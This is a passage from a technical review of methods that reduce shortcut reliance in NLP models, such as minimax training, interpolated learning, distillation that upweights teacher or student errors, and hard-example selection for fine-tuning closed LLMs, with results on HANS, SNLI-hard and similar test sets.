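| MNLI | 84.9% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| HANS | 62.4% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
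| FEVER | 88.4% | 87.1% | 85.3% |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.9% | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 90.2% | 89.3% | 87.9% |
| PAWS | 33.8% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

The fixed weights brought almost all of the gain and reduced typical accuracy less on each task. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the methods differ in other ways and Korakakis and colleagues class Just Train Twice among the methods that use prior information about minority examples. A better experiment would be to freeze the auxiliary after its first few epochs and see whether the learner does worse.

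The new runs match the original minimax scores to within half a point on all six sets. But the baseline on FEVER is higher than before, so minimax training now loses 3.1 points of typical accuracy there, compared with 0.3 in the 2023 paper.

### A clinical-trial task with Mistral

Verma and Raithel (2024), in *DFKI-NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, used minimax training with a much larger learner, the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. They entered a shared competition in which a system reads part of one or two breast cancer trial reports and decides whether a statement follows from the text or contradicts it. The training set had 1,700 pairs. The organisers also tested systems on edited statements. Faithfulness measures whether a system changes its answer correctly when an edit changes the meaning, and consistency measures whether it keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same.

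Adding the auxiliary raised faithfulness from 0.78 to 0.82. The F1 score on the test set stayed at 0.75 and consistency stayed at 0.68, although Verma and Raithel write that consistency improved slightly. They then tuned the settings, which raised the F1 score on the development set from 0.75 to 0.77 but brought faithfulness back down to 0.78. Since the faithfulness gain disappeared after tuning, it could easily be chance.

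Examples that were easy by both the auxiliary's weights and a second measure of difficulty had higher word overlap and were more often entailments, so Mistral seemed to have learned the same overlap shortcut as BERT. But most of the ten hardest examples were hard because the model confused groups of patients with separate trials or had trouble with calculations over many numbers. Upweighting such examples may not help much if the model lacks the skill they require.

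### Interpolated learning and the case against example weights

Two years after proposing minimax training, Korakakis and Vlachos, writing with Weller, were much more critical of example weighting. They argue that it mainly improves a model's last layer, which turns internal representations into labels. In their view, the representations stay much as average-loss training would leave them, or make the shortcut even more prominent. They also say that methods with an auxiliary network are hard to tune and may become unstable if the two networks learn at different speeds.

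Their alternative, interpolated learning, changes the representations directly. A small model, TinyBERT, first trains on the whole dataset, and the examples it gets wrong count as minority examples. For every other example $x_i$ in a batch, the method picks a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and mixes their representations:

$$z_i=(1-\lambda)\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)+\lambda\,f_{\text{enc}}(x_j)$$

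where $f_{\text{enc}}$ is the part of the learner below its last layer and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The learner then trains on $z_i$ with the original label and the ordinary loss. In MNLI, a typical entailment with high word overlap would take on some features of an entailment that TinyBERT got wrong, so overlap would become a less reliable cue. Errors still identify the minority examples, as in Just Train Twice, but the method uses them as ingredients and doesn't weight them more heavily.

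With this method, BERT-base reached 75.6% on HANS, 68.7% on FEVER-Symmetric and 56.9% on PAWS, about 3 to 6 points higher than with minimax training. Accuracy on typical examples was also higher, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. Mixing in the opposite direction, with typical features added to minority examples, lowered accuracy on the minority.

Korakakis and colleagues supported the argument about representations by measuring how easily a separate classifier could extract the shortcut from them. Their measure, compression, is higher when extraction is easier. For word overlap, it was 2.9 after average-loss training, 3.5 after minimax training and 2.7 after interpolated learning, so minimax training does seem to make the shortcut easier to extract.

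That may not be a defect, since a model may need to represent word overlap to avoid being misled by it. The compression scores also don't track accuracy on HANS. Average-loss training and interpolated learning have similar compression but are 13 points apart on HANS. A contrastive method called CNC has a compression of 2.8, well below that of minimax training, yet both reach 72.4% on HANS. The better accuracy of interpolated learning is a stronger argument for it than the probing results are.

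Minimax training took five hours on MNLI, compared with four for average-loss training, five for interpolated learning and eight for Just Train Twice. The complaint about computing time therefore hardly applies to it.

The 2025 experiments also test minimax training on tasks other than inference. It raised minority-group accuracy from 35.6% to 56.8% on the toxic tweets that Michel and colleagues had used, and from 63.5% to 68.4% on CivilComments, close to group DRO's 57.3% and 69.5%. On a benchmark of unfamiliar domains, which doesn't target a particular shortcut, minimax training averaged 69.9%, compared with 69.3% for average-loss training and 72.4% for interpolated learning. Korakakis and colleagues also tried interpolated learning on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and it raised the largest model's HANS score from 78.9% to 84.5%. In those experiments, they compared it only with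 average-loss training.

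## Training a compressed student on the teacher's errors

Engineers who compress a language model to make it smaller and faster usually check it on typical test data, where a good compressed model scores almost as well as the original. In *What do Compressed Large Language Models Forget?*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) also tested compressed versions of BERT on data where common shortcuts fail. Their work, published in 2023, compares several ways to improve the compressed models on such data, including upweighting the training examples that the uncompressed BERT gets wrong.

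### Shortcut use after compression

Du and colleagues studied models compressed from BERT-base by distillation or pruning. The two distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, each have 66 million parameters, compared with BERT-base's 110 million. Their developers had trained them to imitate BERT-base on general text, and Du and colleagues fine-tuned them on the labels of each task. To make the pruned models, Du and colleagues deleted parts of BERT-base during fine-tuning, either the individual weights closest to zero or whole attention heads, the units that relate the words of a text to each other.

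The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. PAWS here means the 677 pairs made from Quora questions.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | Quora Question Pairs | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 34.7 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 89.9 | 31.0 |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 90.0 | 32.4 |
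| Six layers, pretrained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 33.9 |
| BERT-base with 20% of weights pruned | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 33.5 |
| BERT-base with 40% of weights pruned | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 32.4 |
| BERT-base with 70% of weights pruned | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 30.7 |

DistilBERT lost 1.9 points on MNLI but 8.6 on HANS, where its accuracy was barely above the 50% that a model gets by always answering "entailment". Pruning 20% of the weights slightly raised accuracy on MNLI but lowered it by 4.3 points on HANS. Removing 28 of the 144 attention heads left MNLI accuracy almost unchanged but lowered HANS accuracy by 4 to 6 points.

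To compare models, Du and colleagues use a relative-bias ratio. It takes the drop in accuracy from the typical test set to the shortcut test set, as a fraction of typical accuracy, and divides the compressed model's drop by that of BERT-base:

$$F_{\text{bias}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{compressed}}}{\Delta_{\text{BERT-base}}},\qquad \Delta=\frac{A_{\text{typical}}-A_{\text{shortcut}}}{A_{\text{typical}}}$$

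where $A$ is accuracy. A ratio above 1 means that the compressed model is more biased than BERT-base. For MNLI and HANS, the drop is $(84.2-59.8)/84.2=0.290$ for BERT-base and $(83.1-51.4)/83.1=0.381$ for MiniLM, so MiniLM's ratio is about 1.32. Du and colleagues print 1.309, a difference that rounding in the table can just explain.

This ratio can be misleading, and the accuracies themselves are easier to interpret. A model with BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI that always answered "entailment" on HANS would have a ratio of only 1.40, so MiniLM's 1.3 is close to the value for total reliance on the shortcut. The ratio can also improve while accuracy drops on both test sets, as it did on MNLI between 60% and 70% pruning, when it fell from 1.266 to 1.249.

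Du and colleagues conclude that the low robustness comes partly from the compression process, not just from the smaller size. They point out that a six-layer model pretrained from scratch has a lower average ratio (1.130) than DistilBERT (1.159) or MiniLM (1.162). But the model that keeps the first six layers of BERT-base has a ratio of 1.155, and all these small models score between 51% and 53% on HANS. The comparison is fairly clear evidence that small models rely on the overlap shortcut, but only weak evidence that distillation makes them do so. The pruning results are better evidence that size isn't the whole explanation, since a network that keeps 80% of its weights still fits MNLI as well as before.

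### Other datasets and newer models

Compression can raise or lower worst-group accuracy, depending on the dataset. In *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?*, Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto (2024) compressed BERT in 18 ways, using different methods and settings. On MultiNLI, with groups based on negation, worst-group accuracy fell in 16 of the 18 cases, for example from 64.1% to 58.4% with DistilBERT. On CivilComments, it rose in 11 of the 18, and a BERT model with only 4 million parameters reached 54.3%, compared with 52.2% for BERT-base. Gee and colleagues suspect that BERT-base overfits CivilComments and that a smaller model overfits less.

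Their results also depended heavily on the compression method. Storing BERT's weights at lower precision after training reduced worst-group accuracy on CivilComments to 35–37%, but that accuracy reached 60.2% when training took the lower precision into account. Du and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for language inference and the compression methods they tried, but not in general.

In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested a wider range of models, including T5 for text and two families of image networks. They trained teachers with average-loss training and with eight methods for reducing shortcut use, then distilled each teacher into smaller students. The students were generally more biased than their teachers. Compared with models of the same size trained without a teacher, the students had better typical accuracy but almost the same out-of-distribution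 accuracy, so the gap between the two accuracies was wider. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. With average-loss training and the smallest student, replacing a medium-sized teacher with BERT-base increased the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Close imitation can still help when the data available for distillation contain a shortcut. *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) reports that simple distillation methods left students almost at chance on test images, while SubDistill, which aligns the student more closely with the teacher, kept accuracy high. The shortcuts in these images were artificial. Imitation can only protect a student from a shortcut that the teacher avoids, and BERT-base is a poor teacher for avoiding the word-overlap shortcut because it relies on it too.

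### BERT-base's errors as the list of hard examples

In their version of Just Train Twice, Du and colleagues first train BERT-base on the task for several epochs. They then train the compressed model, giving the examples that BERT-base misclassifies twice the weight of the others and rescaling all the weights to average 1.

In the method as described, the teacher supplies only the list of hard examples. The compressed model is trained on the true labels, not the teacher's probabilities, so this isn't distillation in the usual sense.

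It is also only one of the baselines that Du and colleagues compare with the method they propose. Stacey and Rei correctly credit them with bringing Just Train Twice to the student-teacher setting, but this could give the impression that Du and colleagues argue for it.

The upweighting is mild. If the teacher gets a fraction $e$ of the examples wrong, each of those examples has weight $2/(1+e)$ and every other example has weight $1/(1+e)$. With $e=10\%$, the weights are 1.82 and 0.91, and the errors' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 18%. The factor of 6 that Liu and colleagues chose for MultiNLI would raise that share to 40%.

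Another baseline, focal loss, needs no teacher. It multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by a factor that shrinks as the model being trained becomes more confident in the true label:

$$-\frac{(1-p_i)^{\gamma}}{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-p_k)^{\gamma}}\,\ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the true label, $n$ is the batch size and $\gamma$ is 2. In a batch of two examples with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the factors before rescaling are 0.01 and 0.49. Dividing by their mean gives weights of 0.04 and 1.96. These weights change throughout training, as they do in minimax training, but they depend only on the example's own loss.

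The third baseline in the table is ordinary distillation for the task. Du and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base as the teacher and trained the compressed model with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's probabilities and 0.1 on the true labels.

| Training of the compressed model | MiniLM, MNLI | MiniLM, HANS | 40% pruned, MNLI | 40% pruned, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.0 | 54.7 |
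| Plain distillation | 83.1 | 53.7 | 84.1 | 56.2 |
| Focal loss | 83.2 | 55.6 | 84.0 | 56.7 |
| Upweighting the teacher's errors | 82.8 | 55.7 | 83.8 | 56.3 |

Upweighting the teacher's errors raised MiniLM's HANS score by 4.3 points and the pruned model's by 1.6, but lowered their MNLI scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points. Plain distillation improved HANS less for MiniLM and about as much for the pruned model. On FEVER-Symmetric, plain distillation raised MiniLM from 53.4% to 56.5%, while upweighting reached only 53.8%.

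Focal loss did as well on HANS as the teacher-based method without lowering accuracy on MNLI, and it needs only the student's own probabilities. These results give no evidence that BERT-base's errors identify hard examples better than the student's own confidence does. But Du and colleagues didn't tune either method to each dataset, so both might do better with other settings.

### Softer targets on easy examples

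The method that Du and colleagues propose, Robust Model Compression (RMC), reduces what the student can gain from easy examples. It works as follows:

1. Prune BERT-base to five levels between 20% and 85%, which gives five networks of decreasing quality.
2. Compute each training example's loss $\ell_{i,t}$ under every network $t$, and take the variance $v_i$ of the five losses.
3. Rescale the variances to a difficulty $d_i$ between a minimum $\alpha$ and 1:

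$$d_i=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{v_i-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

4. Fine-tune BERT-base on the task and record its probabilities $q_{i,c}$ for each label $c$.
5. Raise these probabilities to the power $d_i$ and divide by their sum:

$$s_{i,c}=\frac{q_{i,c}^{\,d_i}}{\sum_k q_{i,k}^{\,d_i}}$$

6. Train the compressed model to match $s_i$, with a weight of 0.9, and the true labels, with a weight of 0.1.

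The variance is meant to identify examples that a network can classify only while it has enough capacity. Three invented examples show what it measures when $\alpha=0.5$, the value used for MNLI.

| Example | Losses as pruning increases | Variance | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at every level | 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| Lost as pruning increases | 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.4 | 0.656 | 1.00 |
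| Wrong at every level | 3.0, 3.1, 3.0, 3.2, 3.2 | 0.008 | 0.51 |

An example that every network gets wrong therefore counts as easy, although it would be on the list of teacher errors. The two methods can classify the examples with the highest loss differently.

Suppose BERT-base gives 95%, 4% and 1% to the three labels of an easy pair. With $d_i=0.5$, the method takes the square root of each probability, which gives 0.975, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by their sum, 1.275, turns these into 76%, 16% and 8%. For a pair with $d_i=1$, the teacher's probabilities don't change.

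With the usual form of the distillation loss, the student's loss on an example is lowest when it gives the true label a probability of $0.1+0.9\,s$, where $s$ is the teacher's smoothed probability for that label. Smoothing lowers this probability from 96% to 79% here. Once word overlap has made the student 79% sure of an entailment, relying on overlap more raises its loss on that pair.

With this method, MiniLM reached 57.8% on HANS and 83.7% on MNLI, both higher than with any baseline. The pruned model reached 58.6% on HANS and 84.2% on MNLI. MiniLM's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 74.9% on the part of the MNLI development set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and fell from 90.9% to 90.6% on the easy part. The pruned model's average relative-bias ratio over the three tasks was 0.990, slightly better than BERT-base's, but only because of FEVER. On HANS, both compressed models still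 scored below BERT-base's 59.8%, which is not much better than guessing.

It isn't clear how much the difficulty scores contribute. Du and colleagues also tried raising the teacher's probabilities to the power 0.9 for every example, and MiniLM then scored only 53.8% on HANS. But this smoothing is very weak: it would turn the 95% in the example above into 93%, whereas their own method allows powers as low as 0.5 on MNLI, 0.3 on FEVER and 0.2 on Quora Question Pairs. They tuned these minimums separately for each task, using easy and hard subsets of the typical development data. Tuning a single power in the same way would show whether it matters that some examples are smoothed more than others, or whether the student just needs softer targets overall.

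Stacey and Rei's comparison doesn't settle this either, because their smoothing baseline uses the fixed power of 0.9, although they describe it as the one Du and colleagues proposed. It barely changed TinyBERT's accuracy on SNLI-hard, which was 60.1% with smoothing and 60.0% without.

### Weakening easy examples or strengthening hard ones

Upweighting and smoothing both aim to reduce the benefit of using the shortcut. Upweighting changes how much an example contributes to the total loss, while smoothing changes which prediction minimises that example's loss. Under cross-entropy with true labels, a model can always lower its loss by becoming more certain of the correct label, even on an example with a small weight. With softer targets, the loss rises if the model becomes more certain than the target. Smoothing should also keep some effect in a network large enough to fit every training example,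 where weights tend to lose theirs.

Smoothing does little for exceptions that the teacher hasn't learned. For example, suppose the teacher gives a non-entailment with high word overlap and difficulty 1 only a 10% chance of being a non-entailment. The student's loss is then lowest when it gives the true label a probability of $0.1+0.9\times0.1=19\%$, so it learns to repeat the teacher's mistake. Upweighting would double the pull towards the correct answer.

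If the label in this example is wrong, however, the teacher's low confidence in it protects the student, while upweighting trains the student twice as strongly towards the wrong label. The better choice depends on whether the teacher's errors are mostly minority examples or mostly bad labels. Cheng and colleagues give another reason to consider softer targets. In their experiments, distillation tended to make students more confident than models trained without a teacher, and they link this overconfidence to poor accuracy on out-of-distribution data.

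RMC takes more computation, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires training five pruned networks to score the examples. Listing the teacher's errors takes little computation if the teacher already exists, but the list may be nearly empty if the teacher is fully trained.

### A strong teacher and a weak student

Stacey and Rei tested teacher-error upweighting by training TinyBERT on SNLI with BERT's misclassified examples repeated six times. Accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.3% on the SNLI test set and from 57.0% to 55.9% on SNLI-hard, where the method was supposed to help.

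One likely reason is that BERT makes too few errors to represent TinyBERT's difficulties. BERT gets 9.4% of the SNLI test set wrong and TinyBERT 21.8%, so even if TinyBERT repeats every one of BERT's errors, they make up only 43% of its own. The proportion is probably lower on the training data, which BERT has had a chance to memorise. Upweighting BERT's errors also reduces the share of the total weight that falls on TinyBERT's other errors. MiniLM's error rate on MNLI is much closer to its teacher's, at 16.9% compared with 15.8%, which may be why a list of its teacher's errors helped it.

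A student as small as TinyBERT may also be unable to learn the examples that a strong teacher gets wrong, however heavily the loss weights them. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although their target model was BERT itself. BERT improved more on HANS with a weak model's long list of forgettable examples than with its own, much shorter list.

Label errors are likely to make up a larger share of a short list of misclassified examples than of a long one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 training labels are wrong, and that a weak model and a strong model both misclassify all 20 of those examples. If the weak model misclassifies 200 examples in total, label errors make up 10% of its list. If the strong model misclassifies 50, they make up 40%.

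In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) fine-tuned 13 pretrained language models to tag parts of speech in tweets, using a dataset where 5% of the labels came from annotators who disagreed with the final label. They then ranked held-out words by loss. The lower a model's overall loss, the more of its highest-loss words had wrong labels. This is indirect evidence about teachers, because a teacher's error list comes from its own training data, and the teacher may already have memorised some of the wrong labels.

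These experiments don't directly test either explanation. The two studies also differ in their training data, their shortcut test sets and how heavily they upweight the errors. A factor of 6 could be too high for TinyBERT whichever examples are upweighted. In response to the poor result, Stacey and Rei upweight the student's own errors instead and add the teacher's probabilities to its training.

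## Upweighting the student's own errors during distillation

Stacey and Rei's distilled minority upsampling (posted in 2023, revised in 2024) trains a student on a teacher's probabilities and repeats the training examples that the student misclassifies. With a very small student, it raised accuracy on the hard part of SNLI by almost 6 points over plain distillation, whereas repeating the teacher's errors in ordinary training had lowered that accuracy.

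### The loss and the rule for ignoring the teacher

The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the teacher and the student separately on the true labels.
2. Run the student on the training set and list the examples it misclassifies.
3. Make a new training set that contains each listed example six times and every other example once.
4. Train the student on this set to match the teacher's probabilities.

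The loss in step 4 is the squared difference between the two models' probabilities, summed over the examples $i$ and the labels $c$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c}\big(p_{i,c}-q_{i,c}\big)^2$$

where $p$ is the student's probability and $q$ the teacher's. A single copy of an example can add at most 2 to this sum, when the two models are certain of different labels. Cross-entropy has no such limit.

A labelled example contributes to the loss only if the teacher classifies it correctly or gives the true label a higher probability than the student does. The true labels are used for this selection but don't appear in the formula.

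Suppose the true label of a pair is "neutral", but the teacher wrongly favours entailment, giving 70% to entailment, 25% to neutral and 5% to contradiction. If the student's probabilities are 60%, 35% and 5%, matching the teacher would lower the student's probability for neutral from 35% towards 25%, so the rule drops the example. If the student's probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, matching the teacher would raise neutral from 15% towards 25%, so the rule keeps the example, with a loss of $0.1^2+0.1^2=0.02$.

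That pull ends at 25%, and the student still answers "entailment". The rule keeps a mistaken teacher from lowering the student's probability for the true label, but the student can't learn the right answer from a teacher that gets it wrong. Stacey and Rei use the same rule in their plain distillation baseline, so the rule alone doesn't explain the new method's advantage.

### Results with TinyBERT

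In the main experiment, BERT teaches TinyBERT on SNLI, whose premises come from a single genre, photo captions. Stacey and Rei also test the students on MNLI's two validation sets, which contain five genres each. The "matched" set has the same genres as MNLI's training data, but these students never train on MNLI, so both sets are out-of-distribution for them. The table gives accuracy in percent, with distillation results averaged over ten runs.

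| Training of TinyBERT | SNLI test | SNLI-hard | MNLI-matched | MNLI-mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 78.25 | 56.98 | 54.24 | 55.50 |
| True labels, teacher's errors repeated | 76.25 | 55.93 | 52.00 | 52.66 |
| Plain distillation | 80.34 | 60.02 | 55.82 | 57.69 |
| Distillation, student's errors repeated | 80.25 | 65.94 | 54.08 | 55.86 |

The new method gains 5.9 points on SNLI-hard over plain distillation and loses 0.1 on the full SNLI test set. SNLI-hard is the roughly one third of the test set that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. If accuracy on that third rises by 5.9 points while the total stays level, accuracy on the rest must fall by about 3 points, from roughly 90% to 87%. This fits a student that relies less on cues in the hypothesis, which help on the easy pairs and mislead on the hard ones.

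Accuracy also falls by 1.7 to 1.8 points on the two MNLI sets. On MNLI-matched, the student is slightly less accurate than one that never had a teacher. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI in much the same way, so some of SNLI's cues probably predict labels in MNLI too, and a student that uses them less would lose accuracy there. Alternatively, the repeated examples may make the student fit the peculiarities of SNLI's photo captions more closely. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

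### The student's errors and the teacher's errors

Distilled minority upsampling differs from teacher-error upweighting in when it repeats examples and in whose errors it uses to choose them. An appendix to the paper helps separate these two changes by reporting what happens when the examples the teacher got wrong are repeated during distillation. The table gives accuracy on SNLI-hard.

| Training of TinyBERT | Nothing repeated | Teacher's errors repeated | Student's errors repeated |
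|---|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 56.98 | 55.93 | – |
| Distillation | 60.02 | 60.88 | 65.94 |

Repeating the examples that the teacher gets wrong lowers accuracy by 1.1 points in ordinary training but raises it by 0.9 points in distillation. Repeating the examples that the student gets wrong instead adds another 5.1 points in distillation. Most of the gain over plain distillation therefore comes from using the student's errors, rather than the teacher's, to choose which examples to repeat.

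But this doesn't show that the student's errors are a better list of minority examples. When a single teacher both supplies the list and teaches the student, the teacher gets every repeated example wrong. The rule drops some of these examples, and the student's targets for the rest still favour a wrong label, so six copies of them can't teach TinyBERT the right answer.

The student's own list of errors doesn't have this problem. On the SNLI test set, BERT is right on more than half of the pairs that TinyBERT gets wrong. If the training data are similar, the teacher can correct the student on most of the examples in the student's list. A more direct test would repeat only the examples that the student gets wrong and the teacher gets right.

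The student's list of errors is also longer. If error rates on the training data matched those on the test data, repeating TinyBERT's errors six times would give them about 63% of the total weight, compared with 38% for BERT's errors. Length alone probably isn't the explanation, since accuracy on SNLI-hard rose only from 60.9% to 61.2% when Stacey and Rei used a longer teacher list, repeating every example that any model in an ensemble of teachers got wrong.

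The table has no result for training on true labels with the student's own errors repeated. This is the most important missing result, because without it we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on having a teacher. The missing setup is essentially Just Train Twice as Liu and colleagues designed it, with the same architecture for both models.

### Why the same baseline helped MiniLM and hurt TinyBERT

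In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2023), Du and colleagues had improved MiniLM's HANS score by upweighting the teacher's errors. The two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Du and colleagues | Stacey and Rei |
|---|---|---|
| Student | MiniLM, 66 million parameters | TinyBERT, 4.4 million parameters |
| Training data | MNLI | SNLI |
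| Test for the shortcut | HANS (word overlap) | SNLI-hard (cues in the hypothesis) |
| Weight on the teacher's errors | 2 | 6 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 5 epochs | 2 epochs |
| Change on the shortcut test | +4.3 points | −1.1 points |
| Change in typical accuracy | −0.3 points | −2.0 points |

MiniLM is the stronger student, and the two tests also differ in which changes raise a model's score. MiniLM started at 51.4% on HANS, close to the score for always answering "entailment", and it could improve just by giving that answer less often when word overlap is high. SNLI-hard contains all three labels, so giving one of them less often overall would help much less.

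Neither study tuned the weight for its own student. Stacey and Rei took the factor of 6 from Liu and colleagues, who chose it for MNLI. There is little reason to expect the same factor to suit another dataset, a fully trained teacher and a student this small.

In the appendix result on SNLI-hard, repeating the teacher's errors six times during distillation helped slightly, although the student, dataset, test set and factor were the same as in ordinary training, where the repetition did harm. Those four choices can't be enough on their own to explain the harm. Ordinary training pushes TinyBERT, six times over, to fit true labels that BERT itself couldn't predict, while distillation pushes it only towards the probability BERT gave those labels. The harm may therefore come from forcing the student to fit these labels, though the learning rate and training time also differed between the two stages.

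### Larger students, ensembles and word overlap

The gain on SNLI-hard almost disappears with a larger student. Stacey and Rei also used DeBERTa (184 million parameters) as the teacher. With TinyBERT as the student, repeating the examples the student got wrong raised SNLI-hard accuracy from 59.85% to 65.39%, but this time typical accuracy fell by 0.8 points. With BERT as the student, SNLI-hard accuracy rose only from 81.26% to 81.62%, a difference that is statistically significant over ten runs but too small to matter much in practice.

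BERT still gets almost a fifth of SNLI-hard wrong, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the small gain. A larger student makes fewer errors on its training data, and a larger share of them may come from bad labels or from pairs that the teacher can't classify either. On this evidence, the method mainly helps very weak students.

An ensemble can lengthen the list of errors. Stacey and Rei combined the TinyBERT student with seven other models of the same architecture and repeated every example that any of the eight got wrong. They then replaced the single teacher with the average of eight, so that the target for label $c$ became

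$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} q_{j,i,c}$$

where $E$ is the number of teachers.

| Version of distilled minority upsampling | SNLI test | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| One student, one teacher | 80.25 | 65.94 |
| Errors of any of eight students, one teacher | 80.88 | 66.42 |
| Errors of any of eight students, eight teachers | 81.01 | 66.48 |

The ensembles improve typical accuracy more than accuracy on SNLI-hard. The extra models run before or during training, and only one student runs at test time.

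The method also helps against the overlap shortcut. Stacey and Rei used RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) to teach DistilRoBERTa (83 million) on MNLI. The student scored 59.9% on HANS with true labels only, 61.8% with plain distillation and 65.9% with the full ensemble version of the method. Its accuracy on MNLI-matched stayed at about 84%. The ensemble version also used several teachers, so the extra 4.1 points may not all come from upweighting the student's errors. The teacher scored 76.6% on HANS, so most of the gap between the two models remains.

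DistilRoBERTa did about as well with a small number of generated examples aimed at the same shortcut. Stacey and Rei had GPT-3 write a short sentence and then build a second sentence from its shuffled words. They also used GPT-3 to filter out pairs that were incoherent or whose sentences meant the same thing. With 4,695 such pairs, each repeated ten times, and an ensemble of models, DistilRoBERTa reached 65.1% on HANS. When distillation used only these pairs, accuracy rose to 68.3% on HANS but fell to 81.6% on MNLI-matched. Unlike repeating errors, this approach requires knowing the shortcut in advance.

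### Generated pairs from other domains

To improve accuracy on unfamiliar genres, Stacey and Rei used what they call domain-targeted augmentation. They asked GPT-3 for extracts in the style of a magazine article, a travel guide, a work of fiction or a government website, four of the five genres in MNLI-matched. For each extract, GPT-3 then generated hypotheses intended to be entailed, neutral or contradictory. The prompts contained no examples copied from MNLI, and the process produced 47,955 pairs.

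The intended labels were unreliable. Training TinyBERT on them as if they were true lowered its accuracy on MNLI-matched from 54.2% to 45.6%. The method therefore discards them and uses the teacher's probabilities as targets. After training on SNLI, BERT scores about 75% on both MNLI sets, so it makes many mistakes on unfamiliar text, but far fewer than TinyBERT.

Adding the generated pairs to plain distillation raised accuracy from 55.8% to 57.2% on MNLI-matched and from 57.7% to 59.9% on MNLI-mismatched. The gain was larger on MNLI-mismatched, whose genres GPT-3 had not imitated, which suggests that variety matters more than matching the domain. Accuracy hardly changed on SNLI-hard, where the student saw no extra minority examples.

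When Stacey and Rei combined the generated pairs with repeating the student's errors, the student beat plain distillation on all three sets, with accuracy of 56.5% on MNLI-matched, 59.0% on MNLI-mismatched and 66.0% on SNLI-hard. Repeating errors still lowered accuracy on the two MNLI sets, where the generated pairs alone scored 0.6 and 0.9 points higher. With DeBERTa as the teacher, the pairs recovered only 0.2 of the 0.8 points of typical accuracy that TinyBERT had lost.

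### Choosing harder examples for closed models

Companies that offer fine-tuning of closed language models let customers supply training examples but not change the loss or add a teacher's probabilities. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, work within this limit by changing which examples go into the training set. They start with 10,000 SNLI pairs and replace up to 500 for each label, or 15% in total. They replace each pair with one that has the same label, which preserves the label balance. Most of the methods choose the replacements from a second pool of 10,000 pairs.

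They tested several ways to find harder pairs:

- Misclassified sampling takes pairs that the model gets wrong after fine-tuning on the original 10,000. This is the closest equivalent of Just Train Twice.
- Uncertainty sampling takes the pairs on which that fine-tuned model's probabilities have the highest entropy, $-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$.
- Difficulty scoring asks the model, before fine-tuning, to rate each pair from 1 to 10.
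- Joined hypotheses are three hypotheses with the same premise, run together. The label is contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction, otherwise neutral if any is neutral, and otherwise entailment.

Entropy is low for confident errors and high for close calls. If the model gives the three labels probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, the entropy is 0.15, whether or not the 97% is on the right label. With probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%, the entropy is 1.01. Uncertainty sampling therefore skips the pairs that the model gets confidently wrong, which often have bad labels.

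Stacey and colleagues ran the full comparison on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. They divided the out-of-distribution test sets into six hard sets, on which the ordinary fine-tuned model scored below 70%, and five standard ones. They also inspected 50 of the chosen pairs for several methods and counted those whose labels they disagreed with. They averaged accuracy over five runs.

| Replacement pairs | SNLI test | Hard sets | Standard sets | Disputed labels among the pairs |
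|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 | 4% (ordinary SNLI) |
| Random | 92.55 | 59.51 | 79.16 | – |
| Misclassified | 92.32 | 59.39 | 78.62 | 54% |
| Joined hypotheses | 92.56 | 60.77 | 78.93 | – |
| Highest difficulty score | 92.66 | 60.46 | 79.92 | 16% |
| Most uncertain | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 | 24% |

Misclassified sampling chose the most difficult pairs but didn't help, probably because so many of their labels were wrong. Uncertainty sampling did best on the hard sets, with a gain of 1.45 points. The two methods had about a third of their chosen pairs in common. Restricting uncertainty sampling to pairs the model classified correctly removed the gain on the hard sets (59.51%), so the uncertain errors seem useful even though the confident ones aren't.

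The gain is less certain than the table suggests. It wasn't statistically significant over five runs. Over twenty runs it was significant but smaller, at 0.94 points. About four fifths of that gain came from COPA-NLI, a test set Stacey and colleagues built from questions about which of two causes or effects is more likely. Accuracy on COPA-NLI rose from 56.5% to 60.9%, while accuracy on each of the other five hard sets changed by less than a point.

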